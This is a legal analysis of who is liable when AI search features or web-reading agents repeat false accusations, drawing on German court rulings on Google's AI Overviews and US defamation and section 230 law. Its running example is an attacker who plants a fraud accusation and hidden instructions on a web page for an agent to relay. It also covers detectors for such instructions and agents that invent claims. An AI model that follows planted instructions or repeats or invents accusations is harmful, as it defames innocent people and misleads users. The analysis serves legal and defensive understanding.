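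The Munich judges thought neither decision fitted an AI Overview. People can navigate the internet with a list of links, so overviews are convenient but not necessary. Unlike an autocomplete suggestion, which proposes a question, an overview gives an answer. Google can also check an overview without contacting any author, by comparing it with its source pages, but it had not done this even after the publisher complained.

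The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had not made the false claims. The court also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim might have no remedy against anyone when a claim took some work to disprove. It therefore refused to limit Google's duty to obvious cases. It also held that Google could not use the exemption for hosting services in the EU's Digital Services Act.

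But the judges did not decide, as PPC Land also notes, whether an operator must check its overviews before anyone complains. They thought a court might reasonably require a check only after someone points out a possible violation, which the publisher had already done twice. So even in Munich, Google may not be liable for a statement found to be its own until someone has warned it.

### Other rulings, and the appeal

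The Frankfurt Regional Court considered the question before Munich did. In September 2025, it heard a complaint from plastic surgeons about an overview on medical procedures. According to PPC Land, the court accepted that an objectively incorrect overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because this one was not false when read in full. An operator might therefore avoid liability for a sentence that would mislead on its own if the agent's report qualifies it elsewhere. Later that month, as Vetrugno notes, the Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights, which protect reputation under German law, to something a chatbot had fabricated.

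The newest ruling, an injunction issued by the Aachen Regional Court on 24 September 2026, follows Munich. It concerns AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes longer answers and takes follow-up questions. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained on the day a colleague told him, but Google replied that it would do nothing, and a lawyer's letter also failed. The court remarked that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. Because Google had received two notices, the court did not have to settle the question Munich had left open.

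Google told Reuters in June that the Munich case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). There seems to have been no decision on an appeal by early December. German injunction proceedings end at the higher regional court, so this case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, but a case from Hamm may. Vetrugno reports that the Hamm higher regional court found a similar duty in unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed a further appeal.

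### The perfume lists in Berlin

A company in a perfume group brought the Berlin case. When people asked Google for "scent twins", meaning imitations of well-known perfumes, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed some and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its group's trademarks to advertise the imitations, and that Google had either written the lists itself or adopted them.

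On 1 June, the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application. Under EU trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it has some control over the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. The court found neither condition met. It held that an ordinary user recognises AI Overviews and AI Mode as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. It inferred this from the many links, the excerpts and preview images, and the position of the overview above the ordinary results. It concluded that Google did not need to distance itself from the text. It also held that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what third parties had published.

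The Berlin judgment covers more than carefully sourced summaries, because the court said the result would be the same if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, describes the decision as resting partly on a link behind each statement, but the judgment mentions only "numerous" links.

SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings do not necessarily contradict each other, because both courts asked how the output looks to a reasonable user. The Decoder, in *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*, sees a contradiction. The outcomes, at least, are compatible, since a court could accept that Google does not advertise imitations and still find that it accuses a publisher of running a scam. Few people would think that Google was selling perfume, and the Berlin court did not have to deal with a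 claim that appeared in no source. The perfume company had also made clear that its complaint was not about a failure to act after notice.

The Munich judges thought people read an overview as a finished answer, while the Berlin judges thought they read it as a digest of search results. Neither judgment cites evidence of how people read overviews.

The courts also had different ideas of control. The Munich court asked who runs the system, while the Berlin court asked who determines what a particular answer contains. With planted content, the Berlin approach would point towards the attacker, who wrote the page to determine the answer, and the Munich approach would point towards the company whose system let the attacker do so.

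### An accurate summary of a false page

In the Munich case, the AI system added falsehoods to what its sources said. A planted claim is already false in the source, and the AI system may report it accurately. None of these rulings directly decides such a case.

In the Munich case, Google argued that some accusations, such as the charge that the publisher ignored letters, came from customer reviews. The court replied that Google had adopted them in any event, because the overview expressed them in words that the reviews did not contain. Taken literally, this would turn every paraphrase into the operator's own statement, but the passage is short, and the court had already classed the whole overview as Google's. Google had also failed to prove the accusations true, as German law required for claims this damaging.

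There is a good argument for treating even an accurate summary as the operator's statement. Whether the operator has adopted a claim depends on what the reader sees, and a reader cannot tell whether a confident answer was copied from a web page or invented, so if an invented claim looks like Google's own, a copied one does too. The operator's system also selected that page from many others, presented its claim as the answer, and removed the context that might have made a reader suspicious. The operator benefits from the reader's trust, and the injured company loses the same orders whether the claim was copied or invented.

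The best argument against treating an accurate summary as the operator's own statement is that the Munich court's main reasons do not apply to it. The court relied above all on claims that no source contained, but here a source contains all of them. Google could have found its mistake by comparing the overview with the linked pages. An accurate summary would pass that comparison, so the operator would have to investigate whether the page itself was true, and the Federal Court of Justice excused search engines from doing that. The injured company can also sue the page's author, who did make the statement. Every summary uses new words, so if new words were enough for adoption, the instruction to be cautious about finding it would mean very little.

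Planted content weakens parts of that second argument. A right to sue an anonymous attacker may be worth nothing in practice, although the Munich court was concerned with claims that had no other author at all, rather than one who is hard to find. An agent can also look for other sources as well as compare its text with one page. The Aachen court expected Google to use its own AI in much this way once the doctor had complained.

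The point about new words is harder to answer, but a better test would be whether the summary presents the claim as somebody else's. "According to the newsletter, Ostrey is facing fraud charges" paraphrases the newsletter but still attributes the accusation to it. Under this test, German law might treat variant 2 more leniently than the republication rule does. The operator would still have to act on a notice of a clear violation, and it could still adopt the accusation as its own if its report endorsed the newsletter.

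### Variants 3 and 4

In variant 3, the bare assertion, the purchasing manager sees only a statement that Ostrey is facing fraud charges, with no source named. The company that supplies the agent could still say that its product invented nothing, since the newsletter did make the claim.

A German court would probably treat the accusation as the agent supplier's own statement, and even the Berlin ruling would not help that supplier much. The Berlin court did think the result would be the same without an express reference to the source, but it was describing a search page full of links. A manager who asks for a report on a possible vendor wants an assessment to rely on, and this report lacks the features that led the court to think users would see only search results.

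The Munich court's argument about control needs some adjustment for agents, because Google ran both the model and the search engine, whereas an agent's supplier may use another company's model. The court described Google as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, meaning a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. That could also describe the agent's supplier. The supplier may be unable to change the model, but it can decide whether reports may contain unsourced accusations.

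Whether the supplier is liable from the start or only after a complaint could matter a great deal. Anyone can search for their own name on Google, but Ostrey may never see a report written for one manager, and so may never complain. If Ostrey did find out, the supplier could not defeat an injunction just by showing that the agent now words its reports differently. In Munich, the risk of repetition remained even though the overviews had changed, because Google had not given a binding undertaking to stop.

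In variant 4, the attacker invented the prosecution, and the agent invented the claim that Ostrey's finance director left because of it. A court can treat the two claims separately, as the Munich judges did when they assessed the overviews claim by claim. The claim about the prosecution raises the same questions as variant 3, while the invented reason for the departure closely resembles the Munich facts. That reason appears in no source, and the agent's error would have been clear from a comparison with the newsletter and the trade news.

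The invented reason also harms the finance director, whom the newsletter did not mention and who now appears to have left over a fraud case. The director could not sue the newsletter or the trade paper for a connection that neither had made, which is the gap in protection that troubled the Munich court. The invented reason harms Ostrey too, because a real departure makes the prosecution easier to believe.

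The supplier might call the explanation an opinion because the agent inferred it from two reports. German law protects opinions, even poorly supported ones, more strongly than factual claims. The Munich court classed the general charge of dubious business practices as an opinion, but prohibited it because it rested on a connection that did not exist. The court also gave the charge less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express any person's belief. A court would probably also prohibit an explanation that rests on a nonexistent prosecution.

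A careful attacker might not need to write anything false. They could publish a page that places the director's departure next to an account of another company's fraud trial, hoping an agent would connect the two. According to the Munich judgment, German law treats an insinuation as an assertion only if readers cannot avoid the conclusion. If the page left room for another conclusion, the attacker might escape liability for the accusation, and the agent's operator would be the only party to have made it.

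## What counts as knowledge when no person reads what the agent passes on?

A bookshop may stock thousands of books that nobody on its staff has read. If one is libelous, American law usually excuses the shop unless it knew, or had reason to know, what the book contained. The company that supplies the agent in the Ostrey example wants the same treatment, because none of its employees saw the newsletter that accuses Ostrey Castings of fraud or the report that repeated the accusation. But its software processed the newsletter and wrote the report.

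### Booksellers, telegraph companies and tavern owners

This rule, § 581 of the Restatement, covers someone who only delivers or transmits defamatory matter that a third person published. A person has "reason to know" a fact when they hold information from which someone of reasonable intelligence would infer it, or would act as if it were true. "Should know" is a stricter standard, because it can oblige a person to find out. A bookseller therefore has no general duty to read the stock. But according to a comment on § 581, a shop takes a risk if it sells the work of an author or publisher known for scandalous books.

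The rule is older than *Smith v. California*, in which Brennan (1959), writing for the US Supreme Court, gave it constitutional support. A Los Angeles court had sentenced a bookseller to jail for having an obscene book in his shop, under an ordinance that did not require him to know what was in it. Brennan reasoned that a bookseller facing such a law would sell only the books he had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. No bookseller could manage what an older judgment had called "so near an approach to omniscience". Brennan answered the objection that booksellers would lie about what they knew by saying that a court can infer awareness from the circumstances. He left open whether the law could ever require a bookseller to investigate further.

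Brennan's argument depends on how little one person can read. An agent has already processed every page it relays, and software can pick out sentences that accuse someone of a crime. Checking whether an accusation is true is still hard, but the agent's supplier can't claim, as the bookseller could, that learning the contents of what it passes on would be impossible.

Conduits have stronger protection. Under § 612, a public utility with a duty to transmit messages may send one even if it knows the message is defamatory, unless it also knows or has reason to know that the sender had no privilege to send it. In *Von Meysenbug v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1944), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explained that telegraph companies need this protection because the law required them to accept lawful messages and send them promptly, with substantial penalties for delay,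 so their clerks had no time to consider each one. An opinion in a New York case about a telephone company added that such a company, unlike the media, does not process information before putting it out. An agent's supplier has no duty to relay anything, and the agent processes everything it relays. The conduit rule therefore suits the network that carries the report, or the manager's email service, much better than it suits the agent.

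Section 577(2) makes a person liable for the continued publication of defamatory matter if they know it is displayed on property they control and intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove it. The tavern owner with the slur on the restroom wall was in this position. Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, found that courts have not settled whether writers have a similar duty to correct an online article once they learn it is wrong. An agent usually delivers a report once, so there may be nothing to take down. A duty to remove would matter more if the agent had saved the accusation in its notes and would repeat it later.

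Section 581 protects someone who "only" delivers or transmits, so an exact quotation (variant 1) has the best chance of qualifying. If the agent wrote the sentence itself, as in variants 3 and 4, the supplier probably won't be able to use the distributor rule. Knowledge still matters there, because a public figure has to prove actual malice. Even a private company like Ostrey may have to prove it to recover punitive damages if the accusation is a matter of public concern.

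### How screening turned Prodigy into a publisher

Two early court decisions about online services reached opposite results, largely because one company screened what its users posted. *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, an online course page, reprints edited versions of both.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a newsletter called Rumorville had described a competitor as a "new start-up scam". CompuServe carried Rumorville in a forum that another company managed, and the newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to look at it first. The federal court compared the service to a library and ruled for CompuServe because the claimants had no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements. The claimants argued that someone had warned CompuServe that people at the competitor might be hacking into Rumorville. The court found this irrelevant, because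 CompuServe would not have learned from such a warning that Rumorville was accusing anybody.

Four years later, a New York trial court considered anonymous messages that accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. They were posted on Money Talk, a bulletin board run by Prodigy. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day. But it had advertised itself as a family service that controlled its content, it used software to screen messages for offensive language, and its volunteer and contract "board leaders" could delete messages. *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (Ain, 1995) held that Prodigy was a publisher, with the responsibilities of a newspaper. Ain thought bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control.

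Ain contrasted Prodigy with local television stations that had broadcast a CBS programme about apples. The stations had a contractual right to edit the programme and three hours to do so, but they did not edit it, and a court found them not liable. So a company could be better off never using its power to review content than using it incompletely. Prodigy's software screened for offensive language and would not have caught a politely worded accusation of fraud, yet its use counted towards making Prodigy liable for one.

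Congress responded to *Stratton Oakmont* in 1996 with section 230. If that statute does not cover an agent's output, the risk that a supplier will lose a distributor's protection by filtering for planted content seems smaller than the supplier might fear. *Stratton Oakmont* was one trial judge's decision, and adding a filter changes little because an agent that selects and words the text already makes its supplier much less like a library.

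English law gives less protection to a supplier that does not check what its agent passes on. The Defamation Act 1996, which *Godfrey v Demon* (1999) quotes, provides a defence for someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and neither knew nor had reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. All of these conditions must be met, so a supplier that never tried to screen anything could fail on reasonable care alone. It might also fail because the Act's definition of an editor includes anyone with equivalent responsibility for a statement's content or for the decision to publish it. In *Godfrey*, an internet provider kept a posting on its server after the claimant asked for its removal, although it could have deleted it. The court held that the defence was not available for the period after the request.

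### Does the agent's reading count?

Ostrey could cite any of four facts as proof that the supplier knew: the model processed the newsletter, a detector flagged the page, the supplier was aware that attackers plant content, or somebody had complained.

Processing is the broadest of these, and if it counted as knowledge, the distributor rule's knowledge requirement would almost always be met. CompuServe's computers stored and delivered every word of Rumorville, and nobody thought this gave CompuServe knowledge of its contents. A company normally knows things through its people, and an agent is not one of them. The best reply is that CompuServe's computers copied characters without regard to their meaning, whereas a language model can identify an accusation of fraud if asked.

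A federal judge in California has come close to accepting that reply. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money in a stock fraud sued Meta over the Facebook and Instagram advertisements that drew them in. One advertisement appeared to show a well-known Bank of America strategist promoting a free trading group that claimed daily returns of 30 to 40 percent. The plaintiffs accused Meta of aiding and abetting the fraud, which under California law requires actual knowledge of the particular wrong.

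In the March 2026 ruling, the judge agreed with Meta that knowing about fraud on its platforms in general was not enough. As Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, he also accepted that routine review of an advertisement does not usually prove knowledge. He made an exception because these advertisements were so "facially ridiculous" that even a cursory look would have aroused suspicion. Meta pointed out that software had reviewed them. The judge found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to screen advertisements with software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea" what was going on. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool to write an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits. Read broadly, this would mean that a company knows whatever its AI system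 takes in.

Tushnet objects that Meta really had no specific knowledge, and that the ruling penalises a company for having automated review instead of no review. The law professor Eric Goldman makes a deeper criticism in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on his blog. He thinks the judge stumbled onto the question of when a machine "knows" something and treated it superficially. If the ruling instead rests on willful blindness, meaning that Meta deliberately avoided finding out, the judge needed to explain why handing review to software counts as willful blindness when companies now use software for so much of their screening.

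Goldman's criticism is persuasive. A company that relies on bad screening software may well deserve to pay for the damage, but its fault is more naturally called negligence. The judge's remark is also weak authority. He made it in the ruling that denied Meta immunity under section 230, before anyone had produced evidence of what Meta's software had detected. In June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred the claims, and the next month another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases on the same ground.

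The Supreme Court's leading libel case also suggests that unread data does not count as knowledge. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors it could have caught by checking its own news files. The Court held that the files did not show actual malice, because the people responsible for the publication had to have that state of mind themselves. A web page in an agent's context is a little like a clipping in those files, because somebody could have looked at it but nobody did.

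The newsletter also differs from the Meta advertisements because anyone who read the advertisements could see that they were probably false. A careful reader of the newsletter would learn only that it accuses Ostrey of fraud, and companies are sometimes prosecuted for fraud, so the accusation could be true. Even if a court treated the model's reading as the supplier's, the supplier would know what the newsletter alleged but not whether it was true.

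### What a detector's flag proves

Some agents come with a detector, a separate program that checks incoming content for planted instructions. Suppose the detector flags the hidden instruction on the newsletter page. The agent rightly ignores the instruction but still repeats the page's visible claim about Ostrey.

The supplier would cite *Cubby*. The flag concerned an instruction to AI agents and the warning to CompuServe concerned hacking, so neither revealed a false accusation. Ostrey has a good answer to this. Rumorville's competitor was the alleged hacker, so the warning gave CompuServe no reason to doubt Rumorville. But somebody who found a hidden instruction would start to doubt the rest of the page, because an honest trade newsletter has no need to secretly tell AI agents to warn other buyers about a supplier. The Restatement's comment about scandalous publishers supports this inference.

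The strength of that inference depends on what the detector found. Many site owners plant instructions only to deter scrapers, and their pages may be accurate about everything else. A flag that records only "instruction found" is therefore much weaker evidence than one that records what the instruction was.

False alarms matter too, because planted instructions are so rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a detector that caught every such page but also flagged one harmless page in a hundred would raise roughly 10,000 alarms per million pages, and only 8 would be correct. If it flagged only one harmless page in 100,000, it would raise about 10 false alarms for every 8 correct ones, so a flag would be right a little under half the time. In practice, flags are probably right more often than this, since attackers choose pages that agents are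 likely to visit. Still, a flag from the first detector would hardly give a reasonable person cause to infer anything, while a flag from the second might.

If the flag goes into a log that no employee reads, the supplier can compare it to the clippings in *Sullivan*. That argument is stronger when the plaintiff is a public figure, who must prove a state of mind, than under the distributor rule, which also covers having reason to know. A company that built a detector, received its warning and let the report go out unchanged would not be a sympathetic defendant. The model's output may weaken the supplier's position further, since models occasionally point out a malicious instruction and still follow it. If the output describes a page as suspicious and then relies on it, the supplier can hardly argue that the warning appeared only in a log.

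Having no detector might be safer for a supplier under § 581 alone. But Ostrey is a private claimant and can sue for negligence, where the lack of an ordinary precaution would count against the supplier, as it would under the English defence. It is more sensible to have a detector and act on what it flags. The software could exclude the page, or the report could tell the manager that the newsletter contains hidden text aimed at AI systems.

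### Knowing that attacks happen

Every company that supplies a web-reading agent knows that some pages contain planted content. *Cubby* and *Bouck* suggest that this general awareness is not knowledge of a particular falsehood. *Walters v. OpenAI*, the only American ruling to have judged an AI company's fault on evidence, also helps suppliers on this point.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so again. Walters still sued OpenAI. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which is a win without a trial.

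*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Cason's order at length. Cason gave several independent reasons for the decision. The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact without checking it. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the lawsuit was more recent than the information available to the version Riehl used.

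Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a system that it knew would make false statements. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer told the court that a prudent man would not unleash such a system on the public. Cason answered that knowing it can make a mistake does not make a publisher negligent, because OpenAI would then be liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. Walters had also produced no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

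The claim of actual malice also failed. OpenAI's expert had described the company's efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading, and Walters offered nothing to rebut this. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* quotes Cason's conclusion that OpenAI's extensive warnings "negate any possibility" that a jury could find actual malice. Walters had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

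The part about warnings may not apply well to planted claims. OpenAI's expert testified that the answer Riehl received contained contradictions and other red flags, but a planted claim can arrive without any. The agent has just fetched a live page, so it has no reason to warn that its information is out of date, and it can name a source that exists. A manager who has seen a hundred accurate reports may also give little attention to a standard line about possible mistakes. Inforrm similarly questions whether courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. Volokh argues that disclaimers do not immunise AI companies in any case. Ostrey never agreed to accept the risk of errors, even if a user might have.

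The ruling leaves more room for negligence claims than the result suggests. Walters lost partly because he brought no evidence about reasonable precautions. Ostrey could bring some, for example by calling an expert to testify that competing agents look for a second source before they repeat an accusation of crime. Jotwell's review of Volokh's work notes that private claimants might win this way even if nobody had told the company about the false statement. Goldman, though, sees a problem with judging AI companies by industry standards. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets those standards, so it will nearly always meet them, while smaller companies may not.

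A supplier's awareness may fall between general and specific. It might have caught the same newsletter planting instructions a month earlier, or seen a report that someone was attacking metal-parts companies. It still would not know about the accusation against Ostrey, but it would resemble a bookshop that keeps ordering from a publisher with a bad reputation. Under the English Act, courts must likewise consider the previous conduct of a statement's author. Developers and security firms increasingly collect lists of hostile pages, and a supplier that subscribes to such a list will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect a page on it.

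### After a complaint

A specific complaint is the clearest way to establish knowledge, and the law on bookshops, tavern walls and internet providers is consistent on this point. *Starbuck v. Google*, the American case that might have shown how this works for AI, has not reached that question.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. His post on X tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but by February she had told him that she could not solve the problem and had resigned. In the summer of 2025, Google's legal department received two letters from him. Starbuck's lawsuit lists 22 later statements by Google's AI products, all of which he says are made up. They include accusations of rape and stalking, and a claim that he had shot a man in the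 leg.

On 24 July 2026 the Delaware judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to believe the output and showed that it had not acted with malice. Adams declined to consider the warnings yet because the complaint included neither their wording nor how users saw them. *Walters* did not help Google because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient of a defamatory statement believed it.

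Adams repeated the rule from *Sullivan* that a claimant must ultimately prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google said that letters to its lawyers did not show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department was separate from the people who police the AI's output, because managing such products is a team effort. The court had not seen the letters and did not know which statements they mentioned, but it was enough that they might have identified the same accusations and reached someone who could have acted and did not.

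The word "might" is why the ruling settles so little. Delaware lets a claim go forward if success is possible, even if not probable, and *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) calls the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide the point.

Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the AI's own output. According to the complaint, that output stated that the AI had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 different users, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagreed with. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the AI tracked its users and had counted them correctly. At trial, this evidence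 should carry very little weight unless Google's own records confirm it, because a chatbot does not normally have access to usage figures for its answers and can invent a number as easily as a criminal conviction. As further evidence of publication, Starbuck described two people who had approached him about what Google's AI had told them.

The questions *Starbuck* leaves open are its most useful part for planted content, especially who has to receive a complaint and how much it has to contain. Google had told the Munich publisher to use an online form, and a company with a legal department, a support desk and an automated inbox could always say that the complaint went to the wrong one. *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, proposes that a claimant should have to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the statement is false. This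 is a fair demand for a public chatbot, where anyone can type in their own name, but Ostrey may know only that a customer cancelled an order after reading "some AI report". Under a workable rule for agents, a complaint would only have to identify the false claim, and the supplier would have to find the reports that contain it.

### Blocking a claim that can come back

Volokh has the most developed proposal for what a company should do next, which he calls notice and blocking, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. An AI company will almost never know at the design stage that its model will defame a particular person. But once that person complains and points to evidence that the statement is false, somebody at the company knows. If the company does not act fairly promptly, it keeps publishing the statement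 with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsehood, which would satisfy even the actual malice standard.

Volokh suggests that the company could, without retraining its model, filter the output against a table of statements it knows to be false and block any match before the user sees it. He accepts that such a filter would sometimes block harmless sentences about the complainant and sometimes miss the accusation when it is reworded. He thinks the law should require only reasonable steps, and that a company that takes them should not be liable for knowing defamation. If a company says even this is impossible, he thinks it should have to prove it.

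Volokh compares the case to those of the bookshop and the tavern wall. No employee of the AI company wrote the accusation, but booksellers don't write the books they sell either, and they are liable once they know. He considers this liability a minimum, since an AI company builds the program that produces the statement and has more power to prevent it than a bookseller does.

The statements listed in *Starbuck* suggest how hard the filtering could be. According to the complaint, Google's AI linked Starbuck to the 2021 US Capitol riot four times after the two letters. A filter for that claim might have caught the repetitions. But the other statements kept changing, from a restraining order to a military record he had supposedly invented to the shooting, and a table of known falsehoods would not have caught each new accusation.

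With a planted claim, the model keeps finding the same accusation rather than making up a new one. If the supplier blocks the newsletter's address, the attacker can copy the text to another site within minutes, and the agent may fetch it from there. It therefore makes more sense to attach the supplier's knowledge to the claim than to the page. Once the supplier knows that nobody is prosecuting Ostrey, it knows that a second page with the same story is probably false too. A bookseller who receives a complaint learns about one book, but limiting the supplier's knowledge to one page in the same way would make notice almost useless against an attacker who can produce pages faster than Ostrey can report them. Volokh's filter would work here because it checks what the agent writes, not where the agent found it.

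The harder problem is deciding whether the complaint is right. Volokh developed his proposal for invented quotations, which a company can easily test by searching for the article that supposedly contains them. If the article doesn't exist, the quotation is false. A planted claim passes that test because the article exists. If a real source's accuracy is disputed, Volokh is inclined not to make the company investigate, at least when the AI has accurately reported allegations from a credible source.

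An anonymous newsletter is not a credible source, so Volokh's exception should not cover the Ostrey report. But attackers will try to look credible, and a supplier that has to judge the credibility of every source somebody complains about is already doing some of the investigation that Volokh wanted to spare it. The work is manageable when the accusation is that Ostrey was prosecuted, because Ostrey can explain that no prosecutor has charged it and the supplier can search court records. Volokh compares the company's duty with that of a reporter whose subject says that a story is wrong. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld liability against a newspaper that had ignored tapes that might have cleared the man it accused. A bare denial would be weaker, since the scientists' denials in *Edwards* did not oblige the New York Times to drop its story. If the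 newsletter had said only that Ostrey treats its customers badly, the supplier might have no record to search.

Companies could also use the complaints system to hide true accusations. A supplier facing prosecution could deny it and ask every agent company to block the subject, and a cautious agent company might comply without much investigation, much as Brennan feared that booksellers would empty their shelves. A false accusation can also become true later. If a prosecutor charged Ostrey next year, a permanent block would keep the purchasing manager from learning about the charge. It would be safer for the table entry to trigger a new check of court records each time the accusation appears, and for the agent to report the accusation only if the records confirm it.

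## Do the laws that shield online intermediaries cover an agent's output?

If section 230 protects an agent's report, Ostrey Castings cannot win defamation damages from the agent's supplier, no matter how careless the supplier was or how many complaints it ignored. The republication rule and the law on what a distributor knows would then hardly matter. Congress passed section 230 in 1996 with bulletin boards and websites in mind, and no court seems to have decided whether it covers an agent that repeats planted text.

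### The wording of section 230

The main provision, section 230(c)(1), protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", meaning a service or system that lets multiple users reach a server. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have applied this definition to search engines, social networks, online shops and employers that provide computer access. The company that supplies the Ostrey agent is almost certainly a provider, and the purchasing manager is a user.

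Section 230 bars courts from treating a provider or user "as the publisher or speaker" of somebody else's information. Every defamation claim requires such treatment, because the claimant has to prove publication. Claims about a product's design sometimes avoid this bar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a suit over a Snapchat speed filter that allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because Snapchat could have fixed the filter without altering anything its users posted. Ostrey could argue that the agent is a badly designed product, but Ostrey's loss comes from an accusation in a report. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar argument against MySpace as another way of suing it for publishing its users' messages. In variant 6, the loss comes from the agent's payment to the attacker, so section 230 probably gives the supplier little protection.

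The information must also come from "another information content provider". That term covers anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so two parties can be responsible for the same sentence. The attacker is plainly an information content provider for the claim that Ostrey faces prosecution. If the supplier is one too, it is not immune.

### Why a complaint may change nothing

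Soon after the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. The advertisement gave the name Ken and the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts and began to receive death threats. He complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but more like it appeared. Zeran argued that section 230 mentions only publishers and speakers, so AOL could still be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts.

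In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit rejected that argument. It reasoned that distributors are a kind of publisher, so the statute protects them even after a complaint. It also thought liability after notice would defeat the statute's purpose. A service would have to investigate every complaint or delete the post, so people could get posts they disliked removed simply by calling them defamatory. A service that screened posts would discover more problems and so take on more liability, the same problem *Stratton Oakmont* had created.

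If section 230 applies, *Zeran* would make complaining to the supplier mostly useless. The supplier could ignore a letter explaining that no prosecutor has charged Ostrey, and let its agent repeat the accusation the next day. The Fourth Circuit's worry about the number of posts is less convincing for an agent, which can search court records before it repeats an accusation. But courts follow *Zeran* as an interpretation of the word "publisher", and that interpretation does not depend on how hard checking is. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Clarence Thomas suggested in 2020 that section 230 might leave distributor liability intact. The appeals courts that have considered the point have kept the *Zeran* rule.

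The same protection extends to individuals. Ilena Rosenthal received an article by email that accused a doctor of stalking a radio producer, and she posted a copy in two newsgroups that she did not run. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that a "user" is anyone who uses an interactive computer service, and that it makes no difference whether the user actively chose what to repost. The court admitted that protecting people who deliberately spread defamation has "disturbing implications", but left any change to Congress.

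A manufacturer that sets up its own agent can claim immunity as a user, even if it is not a provider. A manager who emails the agent's report to other buyers is passing on information that someone else created, either the attacker or the agent's supplier, so the manager could be immune even if the supplier is not. That immunity would not cover printed copies handed out at a trade fair.

Rosenthal had changed nothing in the article, and the court did not decide when active involvement in creating a post would make someone its original source. One of the judges, Carlos Moreno, added that the immunity should not protect a person who conspires with the author. On that view, a company could not plant an accusation against a rival, send its own agent to find it, and claim to be an innocent user.

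### Who contributed the unlawful part?

The leading case on shared responsibility is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website required people looking for a roommate to fill in a questionnaire that included preferences about sex, sexual orientation and children, and it displayed the answers in their profiles. Housing agencies argued that this broke a federal ban on discriminatory housing advertisements. The Ninth Circuit held that the site had partly developed the answers by requiring them, so it was not immune from liability for them. It remained immune for what users wrote in a box for additional comments.

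Under the court's material contribution test, a site shares responsibility for what its users post when it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A site can edit a post and keep its immunity if the edit has nothing to do with what makes the content unlawful. In the court's example, a user writes that someone did not steal a work of art. The site could correct the spelling and stay immune, but it would be responsible for the libel if it deleted the word "not".

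The sentence about Ostrey is unlawful because it contains a false accusation of fraud, which came from the attacker. An agent that rewords the accusation faithfully does not make it any more false or damaging, so the agent's supplier can argue that a paraphrase is not a material contribution. The supplier loses that argument if the agent reported charges when the newsletter mentioned only an investigation. In variant 4, the agent invents a reason for the finance director's departure, which adds an accusation the attacker never made.

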